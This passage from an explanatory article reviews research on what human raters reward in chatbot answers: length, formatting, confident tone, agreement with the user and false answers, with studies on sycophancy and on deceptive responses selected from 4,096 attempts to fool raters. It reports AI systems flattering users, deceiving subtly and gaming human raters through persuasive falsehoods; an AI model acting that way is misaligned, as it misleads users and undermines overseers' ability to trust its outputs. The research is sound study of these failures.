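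Matching the expectation that GPT-5.3 is the better model doesn't validate the adjusted ranking. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and general ability. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven (from 0.717 to 0.703 for the broadest index), but none of the drops was statistically clear. The broadest index also didn't include GPT-5.3. These results therefore don't support the idea that style control brings a ranking closer to capability. The benchmarks are also a poor test of the quality of advice on, for example, a tenancy dispute.

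### What goes with a higher score in PRISM

A leaderboard vote mixes the habits of models with the tastes of whoever happened to turn up. The PRISM dataset allows a closer comparison because the same person scored up to four responses to the same message. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used 29,347 of these scores from 1,396 people. They fitted this model:

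score = conversation baseline + sum of (weight × feature) + model + screen position + error

The conversation baseline removes differences between strict and lenient raters and between easy and hard prompts. The model term removes any general advantage that one of the 21 models had over the others. With these differences removed, the analysis shows how scores varied with twelve features that a program could measure in the text.

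Responses one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale, the largest weight of any feature. The weights were 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt, 1.93 for lists and headings, and 1.58 for coherence. Language that refused a request or disclaimed ability as an AI was associated with scores 2.14 points lower. Phrases of caution had a weight of 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. For comparison, a person's best and worst scores in a conversation typically differed by 52 points.

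The length effect was smaller when both responses came from the same model. In later turns of each conversation, participants scored two samples from one model, and an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a score 1.84 points higher. The effect of relevance fell to 1.12 points and the penalty for refusals to 0.81. One possible explanation is that when different models answer the same question, the model with more relevant knowledge also writes more. Adjusting for each model's general strength wouldn't remove that advantage, but two samples from one model draw on the same knowledge. Later turns also differ from opening ones in other ways, though, so the smaller length effect may have other causes.

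The responses were short by current standards, with a median of 57 words, because PRISM capped their length and used models from late 2023. A "longer" response was often a full paragraph instead of two sentences. It would be a mistake to apply the 5.56 points to a comparison between 800-word and 1,600-word responses from a modern assistant.

The statistical model leaves most of the variation in scores unexplained. Which chat model wrote a response and where it appeared on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding the twelve features raised this to 25.6%. None of the features measures whether a response is true. The closest one counts numbers and capitalized words, on the theory that informative text contains more of both, but false details such as the invented university trial in the vitamin C answer would also raise that count.

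*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure how errors affect people's votes. It used GPT-4-Turbo to grade responses from about 5,200 early Chatbot Arena comparisons on 29 properties, including the number of minor, moderate and severe errors. With everything else equal, a response with fewer severe errors won 63% of human votes. A response with fewer moderate errors won only 52%, and fewer minor errors made no difference. People disliked responses that admitted their limits, and when a prompt expressed an opinion, they rewarded support for that opinion more than any other property.

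When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, a response with fewer severe errors had a 76% chance of winning. The comparison with human raters favors GPT-4-Turbo because it also decided what counted as an error. Any correct statement it mistook for an error would make people look less careful than they were. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the errors it listed, so mislabeled errors are a real problem but probably don't account for the whole gap, and the low weight on smaller errors is harder to dismiss.

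### What people say they value

Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how important various qualities were to them, from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6, factual and informative content 88.7, and safety 80.5. The survey did not include length, formatting or refusals, but these and two other omitted features explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the seven features Chen and colleagues had designed to match the survey's wording.

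Chen and colleagues tested whether people who rated a quality as more important also gave more weight to the matching feature. On average, they gave it only 0.09 points more weight, with a standard error of 0.08.

The result changed when the researchers measured the qualities by how participants perceived the models. They used one half of the participants to estimate how factual, creative or safe each model seemed, then looked at the other half's scores. People who gave a quality high priority scored models higher if the first half had seen that quality in them, by an average of 0.93 points. When the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality, the average was −0.06. The stated priorities were therefore reflected in the ratings, but the text measures were mostly too crude to detect this.

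The same data suggest why raters reward length. Participants rated longer responses as more factual and said that they covered more viewpoints, but nobody checked whether those responses really were better informed. The count of numbers and capitalized words had almost no connection with how factual a response seemed. A person who cares about facts can therefore choose the longer response because it looks better informed, and sincerely give that as the reason.

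Reasons that people give for individual choices have the same limitation. In PRISM, these reasons matched participants' perceptions of the response much more closely than any measurable feature of its text. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to infer the reasons for 18,319 Arena votes. GPT-4o listed clarity in 48% of them, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%. But it had been given the result of each vote, and a list that includes both thoroughness and conciseness can explain a win for almost any response. Fifty people who checked the reasons found them plausible, but they too were guessing at strangers' motives. Plausibility is weak support, since people in Wu's experiment sincerely defended choices they had never made.

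Direct comments about length were more informative. In written comments after each conversation, at least 24% of PRISM participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. Participants who had asked for brevity in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Their survey priorities added little further information.

There are also real differences in how much people reward length. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight on length had a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17 across people, on a scale adjusted for how widely each person spread their scores. If those weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people score longer responses lower. Identifying these people is much harder, because each person had a median of only six conversations, and weights estimated from two halves of a person's data had a correlation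 of only 0.02.

### Different datasets reward different things

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, identified features from the comparisons themselves rather than choosing them in advance, as analysts had with length, formatting and refusals. They represented the difference in meaning between each pair of responses as a list of numbers, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such a list into a few recurring patterns. A language model described each pattern, such as "uses emojis", and the researchers kept the descriptions that were accurate on new pairs. They then estimated how much each pattern changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

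They applied the method to seven datasets. Two preferences appeared in all of them, one for direct and relevant answers and one for structured formatting over plain paragraphs. Most of the others belonged to particular datasets, and some reversed direction:

- On Arena, refusing a request lowered the chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14.
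- Arena voters liked an informal tone. In PRISM, an informal tone had the largest negative effect of the general features the researchers compared.
- Flippant jokes helped on Arena and in a set of Reddit comments but hurt in HH-RLHF.
- Reddit users preferred a critical stance that dwelt on harms, while raters in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, marked it down.

Some differences between groups of raters are reasonable, because someone reading Reddit for fun and someone paid to assess an assistant want different things. But developers often train on a mixture, as NVIDIA did with Arena votes and its own data. A reward model given only the responses and the winner may then learn an average that suits neither group.

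HH-RLHF contains a preference closer to the vitamin C example. Responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected were 14 percentage points less likely to win when the alternative answered directly. Raters may reasonably dislike evasion, but a reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalize admissions of doubt.

Raters can only choose between the responses they are given, so the way a dataset's makers produce those responses limits which preferences the ratings can show. For example, if neither response misquotes a source, the rater's choice can't show what they think of misquotation. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, so the responses differed in tone, style and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked a single model for four deliberately varied answers, so the answers differed more in content.

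Community Alignment also shows that a regression on the responses alone can suggest the wrong cause for a preference. Options that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

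The study provides little evidence about accuracy. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numerical summaries of meaning they used were unlikely to capture whether an answer was correct.

### Do raters prefer to be agreed with?

Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they examined, and a popular explanation is that raters reward it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in the HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment datasets. They kept the 41,783 interactions in which the user had made at least one claim. A language model judged whether each claim was valid and rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers then counted how often the preferred response was the more agreeable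 one.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

All three gaps are positive but none is large, partly because the two responses in many pairs were equally agreeable. When one response was more agreeable, it won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment.

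Agreement is often the right response, such as when a user says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, where the response should have corrected or qualified the claim, the gaps shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred responses were also less likely to strongly challenge a valid claim, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena and 2.5 in HH-RLHF. Raters' preference for agreement therefore partly reflects a justified dislike of being wrongly corrected.

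The direction of the effect varied between datasets only for particular kinds of claim. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena voters were judging answers to their own prompts, so a response that challenged a claim was challenging the voter. Even so, when voters had made an invalid claim and sounded open to correction, they slightly favoured the response that disagreed with them.

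These figures come from an automatic grader, and graders often disagree. When three language models judged which of two responses was more agreeable, their pairwise kappas were between 0.29 and 0.41, though all three found a positive overall gap in every dataset. Random grading errors would tend to shrink the measured gaps, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger. The comparison also didn't control for length or warmth, so agreeable responses may have won because they were longer or warmer.

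Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. The data do seem to weaken the broad claim that people reward agreement whatever the circumstances. But the conclusion is less reassuring for a developer who trains on Arena votes, because those voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims.

### Better answers or only longer ones

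Every association above has two possible explanations. Voters may be swayed by length and formatting regardless of content, in which case style control removes a bias. Or good responses may tend to be long and well organized because they cover more and are easier to follow, in which case style control removes part of the credit they deserve. Both can be true at once, and nobody knows how much each contributes.

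Several patterns in the French data fit the second reading. Extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning in comparisons between shorter answers but only 6.3% between longer ones, as one would expect if short answers often leave something out. Measuring length in tokens exaggerates this difference, since 200 more tokens can double a short answer but barely change a long one. Code blocks were associated with winning on coding tasks and losing on ordinary writing tasks, so voters seem to reward formatting where it is useful. However, the task categories came from simple keyword rules, and about a third of prompts didn't fit any of them.

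Other patterns suggest that presentation itself influences votes. Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when voters had seen only one exchange and 3.1% higher odds when they had seen several. Voters may rely on visible cues until they have better evidence, although those who chose to continue a conversation may have differed from the start. Zilinskas and colleagues also report that highly ranked models format more, with a correlation of 0.60. Because the ranking comes from the same votes, this could mean either that formatting wins votes or that better models format more.

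An unintended experiment on Compar:IA provides much stronger evidence that voters respond to more than the text. From March 2026, Compar:IA sometimes reused a stored answer when someone entered a prompt that the same model had already answered. A random draw decided whether the visitor watched the model write a new answer or saw the old one appear all at once. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters also called them superficial and incorrect more often when they appeared all at once.

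Compar:IA's designers had expected faster answers to do better. People may give credit for work they can watch, or may find text easier to follow when it appears gradually, but the votes don't show which explanation is right. The experiment shows that something with no bearing on quality can have a large effect on votes, and even on complaints about accuracy, though it doesn't show that length or bold text sways voters in the same way.

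An equally well-controlled experiment on formatting would be easy to run. An arena could show the same response with bold text and headings to half of voters and without them to the other half, then compare the win rates. Zilinskas and colleagues propose this experiment and predict that, if formatting serves as a cue, the effect will be larger in the first exchange than in long conversations. A difference in win rates would show that formatting affects votes. But headings might also help people find what they need, so researchers would have to test whether readers of the formatted version understood more or made better decisions before calling the effect a bias.

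Length is harder to isolate because extra words usually add information. A researcher could test three versions of a response: the original, one padded with repetition, and one as long as the padded version but with additional relevant information. If raters choose the padded and informative versions over the original equally often, they are rewarding length or the appearance of thoroughness. If they favor only the informative version over the original, the preference for longer responses in the existing data mostly reflected their content.

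Existing ratings could also help if experts assessed the accuracy and completeness of a random sample of responses without knowing which had won. Adding their assessments to the regression would show how much of the weight on length remains. In the example of the wordy and terse models, suppose the experts found the wordy model's longer responses more complete in exactly the comparisons it won. The weight of 0.61 would then shrink towards zero, which would remove the case for moving the terse model into first place.

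A developer who trains on the votes has a problem under either reading. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature when that feature didn't cause the preference. Even if every long response in the data won because it was more complete, a reward model that learned to score length would also score padding highly.

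## Experiments on factual errors, confident tone and agreement with the user

Zilinskas and colleagues propose showing raters the same response with and without formatting. Researchers can use the same method to measure the effect of agreement with the user, a confident tone or an invented trial.

Research on errors also needs an independent standard, meaning that someone other than the raters has to establish which responses are wrong. Suppose a share e of the responses contains an error, and people flag a share h of those and a share f of the accurate ones. Then

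share flagged = e × h + (1 − e) × f

If 20% of responses contain an error and people flag 20% of responses, they may have caught every error without raising false alarms, or they may have flagged responses at random. The only way to know is to check whether the individual responses they flagged contain errors.

### How much a factual error costs

For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written originals. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a refusal, a factual mistake or a distortion of something in the request.

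The annotators who checked for errors had to be a separate group from the people who gave overall scores, because looking for errors changes how people score. When the annotators also gave overall scores, these correlated more strongly with nearly every kind of error than did the scores of people who had never seen the list of error types.

Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the first group's score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and distortions of the request also lowered it, but far less. Four kinds of error had no detectable effect, though they were so rare (under 1% of texts) that an effect would have been hard to detect.

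In this first experiment, the low weight on factual errors shows that an overall score is a poor record of them, but it leaves open whether the scorers missed the errors or forgave them. The error labels came from crowdworkers, and there was no independent standard to check them against. Annotators agreed almost perfectly about refusals, which are easy to see (0.94 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure), but less about factual errors (0.64). If they overlooked many factual errors, the texts they labelled accurate include many inaccurate ones, and the regression will underestimate how much an error lowers the score. The annotators were also told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and the scorers were not, so the scorers may have missed errors that the annotators found by searching.

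### The mismatched-response test

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. For example, a request to describe a lawnmower might be paired with a competent description of a kettle. That response is useless as an answer, but the mismatch doesn't make its claims about the kettle any less true.

Crowdworkers scored the mismatched response below the one beside it more than 97% of the time, so they were reading the responses. They rightly marked the mismatched responses as irrelevant and didn't mark them as more repetitive. But they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request.

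Some annotators may have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question". But annotators were also more likely to say that a mismatched response contradicted itself. The same explanation works less well here, because whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form a general impression of a response and let it influence their answers to specific questions.

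If a developer adds a separate question about accuracy, the answers will therefore partly reflect raters' overall impression of the response. The same process could also raise a response's accuracy ratings, if something else about it makes a good impression.

### Confident tone and missed errors

To test whether tone has this effect, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new responses from five models. Some prompts were unaltered, and others included a hidden instruction. Some of these instructions were to write assertively, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", or to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the subject. Others were to use simple or complex language. As before, one group of crowdworkers scored quality and another marked errors. A third group rated the tone.

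Telling a model to sound confident might change how many errors it makes as well as how it sounds. The three authors themselves therefore checked 300 examples for each type of error. They left refusals out of the comparison because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

| Tone | Annotators found a factual error | Authors found a factual error | Most that annotators can have caught |
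|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Unaltered | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the first figure by the second, which assumes that annotators raised no false alarms. If they did raise any, they caught even fewer real errors. On these figures, annotators missed about four in five factual errors in ordinary text and nine in ten in assertive text. Distortions of the request followed the same pattern. Annotators found them in 2.6% of assertive responses, while the authors found them in 19.3%. Complex language had little effect on the number of factual errors annotators reported.

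The authors made only 300 checks across five kinds of instruction. Their percentages match 14 errors in 57 assertive responses, 12 in 59 unaltered ones and 6 in 48 cautious ones, which is too little data to show that assertive responses contained more errors. The authors also knew what they expected to find and could see the tone of the responses they were checking. But these problems can't plausibly explain the whole gap between the authors' and annotators' error rates. Even if only 15% of assertive responses contained errors, which is near the bottom of the margin of error, annotators would have caught at most about one in seven of them.

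The result for cautious text is harder to interpret because Hosking and colleagues compared overall rates, which fit two explanations. Annotators may have checked hesitant claims more carefully and caught more errors, or they may have distrusted hesitant text whether or not it was wrong. If they wrongly flagged 5% of the accurate cautious responses, they caught only about 22% of the real errors, about the same as the maximum for ordinary text.

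Working conditions probably explain many of the misses. Annotators earned £0.60 for checking a pair of responses, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. That left little time to read both responses and go through a list of possible errors, let alone search for sources. In the first experiment, the researchers also kept only the most common of four labels for each response, and the set-up here was similar. An annotator who looked up a claim and found it false would be outvoted by three who hadn't checked. A careful expert with more time would do better, but people who give overall scores usually work in conditions more like these. In this study, they were paid half as much per pair and so had about half the time.

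Responses rated as more assertive also scored higher for quality, with a strong correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, because good responses may sound more assured. The wording of the question makes this explanation more likely. The form called the property "persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and people would probably call a well-explained answer persuasive whatever its tone.

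The hidden instructions give somewhat better evidence about cause. Responses written to be assertive scored slightly above the unaltered ones, and cautious responses scored lowest. However, the instructions changed more than tone. When one model was told to be cautious and asked how to make sloe gin, it said it didn't know much about that and explained how gin is made in general. It gave a recipe when told to be assertive, so a rater may have preferred that response for reasons other than its confidence. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, so the instruction removed some errors along with some of the content.

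The models in this experiment are more than three years old. Current assistants make fewer mistakes that a quick search would expose, and the rest are likely harder to spot, so the percentages in the table are a poor guide to how many errors raters miss today. The finding on tone may be less outdated, because it depends on readers, who have changed less than the models.

### Academics looking for errors in newer chatbots

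*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a more recent and much smaller study by Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, had three evaluators judge responses from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat over three rounds. Two analysts judged the same responses before reading what the evaluators had written. All of them were academics in communication technology, and they knew the study was about the quality of chatbot responses.

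In the third round, the prompts were about things that don't exist, and the evaluators had to report errors. One prompt was about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education. Le Chat said that UNESCO had adopted the charter in May 2025 and described its contents. Gemini correctly said there was no such charter, but still listed changes, using whatever documents it had found. None of the three evaluators objected to Gemini's list.

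The evaluators often treated length and the number of references as signs of quality. In a plan for a mid-May trip to Japan, Le Chat recommended cherry blossom festivals that would be over by then and mentioned the problem only at the end. Evaluators rarely reported such misplaced information, and they tended to like extra detail even when it was irrelevant. They also recorded complaints under the wrong criterion, for example by writing about how thorough or up to date a response was under "correctness". This closely resembles the spillover in the mismatched-response test, even though these evaluators had research training and their form had many separate questions.

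Oliveira and colleagues describe individual cases and don't give a detection rate, so their results can't be compared with the 9% or 21% above. The participants were only three colleagues from one university, and they reported being overwhelmed by the workload. The study is mainly useful as a counterexample, showing that people with a research background who use current chatbots and are explicitly asked to find errors may still not report a response built on a false premise.

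Neither study told raters which responses were false, so neither can separate raters who were fooled from raters who didn't care.

### When people know that an answer is false

In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) tested whether people prefer a false answer even when they are told it is false. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk two ChatGPT responses to a question about an event too recent to be in the model's training data. The instructions said that in one response ChatGPT said it might not know the answer, and that the other gave false information. Participants preferred the false answer in 247 of 355 comparisons (69.6%).

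A second group faced the same choice, but then had to say whether a sentence from their chosen response was true or false, with a 30-second wait if they got it wrong. They still chose the false response in 68% of 400 comparisons, and when they did, they judged the sentence correctly 85% of the time. So in 232 comparisons (58%), participants chose the false response and then correctly judged a sentence from it. Some of those correct judgments would be guesses, but most of these participants seem to have understood what they were choosing.

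An answer seems useless to someone who knows it's false. Participants, like other paid raters, weren't going to act on the answers, so they may have judged which response looked more like a proper one. When asked directly, though, the second group rated the importance of ChatGPT providing only accurate information at an average of 4.8 out of 5, and the importance of providing information even if it's incorrect at 1.25. In their comments, participants said they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted not knowing something.

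One explanation, roughly the one the researchers give, is that people value accuracy in principle but forget it when reading a fluent answer. Another is that some participants didn't take the choice seriously. The odd results by education leave that possibility open. In the second group, people with bachelor's degrees chose the false answer about three quarters of the time, while those with more education and those with less both mostly avoided it, though the smaller categories had only a handful of people. Each participant made five choices, so the 355 comparisons come from 71 people and the result is less certain than the reported statistics imply.

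Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues ran another pair of experiments that is prominent in the paper but provides weaker evidence about tolerance of falsehood. Participants chose between an ordinary response and the same response with true sentences in bold and underlined, and false ones in grey and crossed out. They preferred the ordinary version 60.1% of the time, but both versions contained the same false sentences, and several people said that the plain one looked neater. When participants knew that they would have to answer questions about accuracy, they preferred the ordinary version only 51% of the time, which suggests that people accept ugly formatting when they need the information it gives.

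The experiments with admissions of ignorance are the better evidence that raters sometimes know a response contains a falsehood and reward it anyway. They used GPT-3.5 and an artificial choice, so the 70% figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how often this happens in real ratings. But the results give developers a reason to doubt that better fact-checking tools would be enough without clearer instructions.

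### Corrections against persuasive falsehoods

Users often state false beliefs, and a response can please them by agreeing. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether raters encourage this. They first took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 judge which response had more of each of 23 features. A regression on those features predicted 71.3% of the human choices in held-out data, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

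Matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which response won, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped a response to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%.

This was early evidence that agreeing with the user helps a response win votes, but the feature was very broad. GPT-4 judged which response agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so even giving a vegetarian recipe to someone who asked for one could count as agreement. In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement and found that the inappropriate kind had an advantage of only about two points in the same dataset.

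Sharma and colleagues then assembled 266 misconceptions, from "vaccines are dangerous" to "the sun is yellow when viewed from space", and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. Crowdworkers chose between a response that corrected the user and explained why, and one that argued for the misconception. They were told not to look anything up. Five people judged each pair, giving 1,330 comparisons.

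People tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions, the ones Claude 2 rated more likely to be true. The paper's two much higher rates of choosing the false response are for the reward model used to train Claude 2, not human raters. That model scored the false response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time, but the bare corrections were single sentences such as "I don't think that's right." It usually scored corrections with an explanation higher than the false response, though it favored the false response 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

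Some of the hard items are also debatable. Whether "we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic" depends partly on what counts as an epidemic, and the researchers acknowledge that a few of their misconceptions may be true. A rater who preferred the supposedly false response on such an item may not have been wrong.

#### Why selection makes falsehood look stronger

The false responses in this experiment were far from typical. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts for each misconception, and kept the one a reward model scored highest. They don't describe selecting the corrections this way.

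Raters can come to prefer a false response to its correction without valuing truth any less, if the false response is the most appealing of many attempts. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a typical false response is 2 points less appealing than the correction on the Bradley–Terry scale, so it wins about 12% of the time. If the appeal of different attempts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the most appealing of 4,096 attempts will be about 3.6 points above the typical one. That puts it 1.6 points above the correction, so it wins about 83% of the time.

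The real boost must have been smaller, since a reward model made the selection and its scores only partly match human raters' preferences. Still, the example helps explain why persuasive falsehoods can do well in an experiment while inappropriate agreement has only a slight advantage in ordinary preference data. There, nobody has refined the agreeable response more than the other one. Many pairs involve no misconception, or contain two responses that handle one equally well. Raters may also be free to check facts.

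The experiment is still relevant to training, because a developer who runs optimization for long enough may end up with responses more like the best of 4,096 than the typical one. Ordinary preference data show how raters treat responses from current models. The experiment comes closer to testing how raters would cope with a model that had become very good at persuading them.

This experiment is a weak test of flattery, however, because the crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions and the false response agreed with someone else. Sharma and colleagues expected this to make the crowdworkers' judgements more reliable. People judging a response that agrees with their own beliefs might do worse.

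### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on agreement with the user in quarrels between people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a situation taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Half the participants read GPT-4o's reply, and the others read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to give the forum's verdict and arguments in the same style.

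In the other experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

Participants rated the quality of the agreeable responses about 9% higher in both experiments, a difference of 0.46 on a seven-point scale in the live conversations. They also trusted the agreeable model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Agreement also made people surer that they had been right (by about one point out of seven in the live conversations) and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship (by about half a point).

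The version published in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with another 801 people, some of whom believed that a human had written the reply. That belief made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the earlier experiment, a warm, chatty style also made no significant difference compared with a neutral one. The agreement itself seems to have mattered, rather than the friendly tone that often comes with it.

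Participants don't appear to have noticed that the agreeable chatbot was humouring them. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants used those words for the disagreeing chatbot. So the higher ratings probably don't come from people who recognized flattery and enjoyed it anyway, as some participants in *Fool Me, Fool Me* seem to have done with false answers.

The ratings in the live experiment are hard to interpret because the alternative to the agreeable chatbot was instructed to find the user's behaviour "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had presumably behaved quite well and were right to rate the critical advice lower. A chatbot that weighed both sides would have been a fairer comparison, and might have scored as well as the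 agreeable one or better.

The imagined quarrels are better in this respect because the forum's verdict provides a standard, and the quality gap was as large in percentage terms. But that standard is the opinion of strangers who heard one side of the story, and a participant could reasonably disagree with it. Both experiments also measured what people said they intended to do, without checking whether they later apologized.

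### Agreement without any false statements

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 with the help of a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants stated their best guess and how sure they were, and the chatbot gave them new examples between rounds.

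Most people start with a guess narrower than the true rule, such as "even numbers going up by two". An agreeable chatbot can offer 8, 10, 12. These numbers follow the true rule, so the answer contains no error, but they also fit the wrong guess and so can't show that it is wrong.

Such examples can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a participant thinks the narrow rule and the true rule are equally likely, and that one in ten sets of even numbers goes up by two. If the participant assumes the chatbot picks examples at random from those that fit the rule, then 8, 10, 12 is ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the true one. After two such examples, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. The participant's mistake is to assume the chatbot picks its examples this way, which they cannot check.

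When the chatbot gave random examples that ignored the participant's guess, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 8.4% when it chose examples to fit the guess. Only 5.9% found it with GPT-5.1 behaving normally, which raised participants' confidence about as much as the deliberately agreeable version did. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of random examples a little, because more people dropped out of that group and those who stayed may have been better at puzzles, but this could hardly explain the fivefold difference between that group and the one using normal GPT-5.1.

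Batista and Griffiths didn't ask participants to rate the chatbot, but they cite a 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their views, and people rated the agreeable responses as higher quality. The number puzzle could connect the two results if participants rated the chatbot at the end of the third round and again after learning the rule. If the ratings fell sharply the second time, the first ones would have measured how helpful the conversation felt.

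## Experiments on misrepresentation, false authority and fallacies

The chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle misled people without stating anything false. Ordinary answers can mislead this way too, for example by leaving out an inconvenient result or quoting an expert on a subject outside the expert's field. These are rhetorical flaws, features that make a text more convincing without making it better supported.

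### One question, two answers

Suppose the owner of a 20-person firm asks whether a four-day week would work there. The only evidence is a trial, invented for this example, at 40 firms. Thirty of them kept up their output, and most of the ten that didn't had to answer customers every day. Response A reports all of this and suggests trying the idea for three months. Response B recommends the change and contains four flaws:

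| Sentence in response B | Flaw | What a rater would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| The trial covered 60 firms. | Factual error | The number of firms in the trial report |
| Three quarters of the firms kept up their output. | Misrepresentation | The rest of the report, to see which firms struggled |
| A Nobel Prize-winning chemist calls it the future of work. | False authority | Whether the chemist said so, and whether a chemist would know |
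| A design studio in the next town switched and its profits rose, so yours will too. | Fallacy | Whether one firm's profits are a good reason to expect the same |

A rater can find the error in the first sentence by checking the trial report, and correcting 60 to 40 hardly changes the advice. The second sentence is true, so a rater who checked each statement against the report would accept it. Yet it could do the owner the most harm if the firm has customers to answer every day. A rater could object to it only if they knew what it leaves out.

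The chemist's endorsement may also be real, in which case the rater has to judge whether a chemist's opinion about running a firm should count as evidence. If the endorsement is invented, a search may turn up nothing, but that doesn't prove the chemist never gave it.

A reader can find the flaw in the last sentence without a search. The studio may well have switched and its profits may have risen, but one firm's results are a poor basis for predicting another's. This is a hasty generalization, one of many fallacies, which are errors in reasoning that can look sound.

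Comparing two responses can help a rater notice an omission. Response A mentions the firms that struggled, so a rater who reads both may see that response B doesn't. If both left those firms out, nothing in the text would reveal the omission.

### Who catches a fallacy

Fallacies are the easiest of these flaws to study because readers can identify them from the text alone. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Each person read 32 comments, half of which contained one of eight common fallacies. One group saw no information about the author. The other groups were told that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human assisted by an AI, or an AI assisted by a human. People had actually written all the comments with AI assistance.

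| Stated author | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

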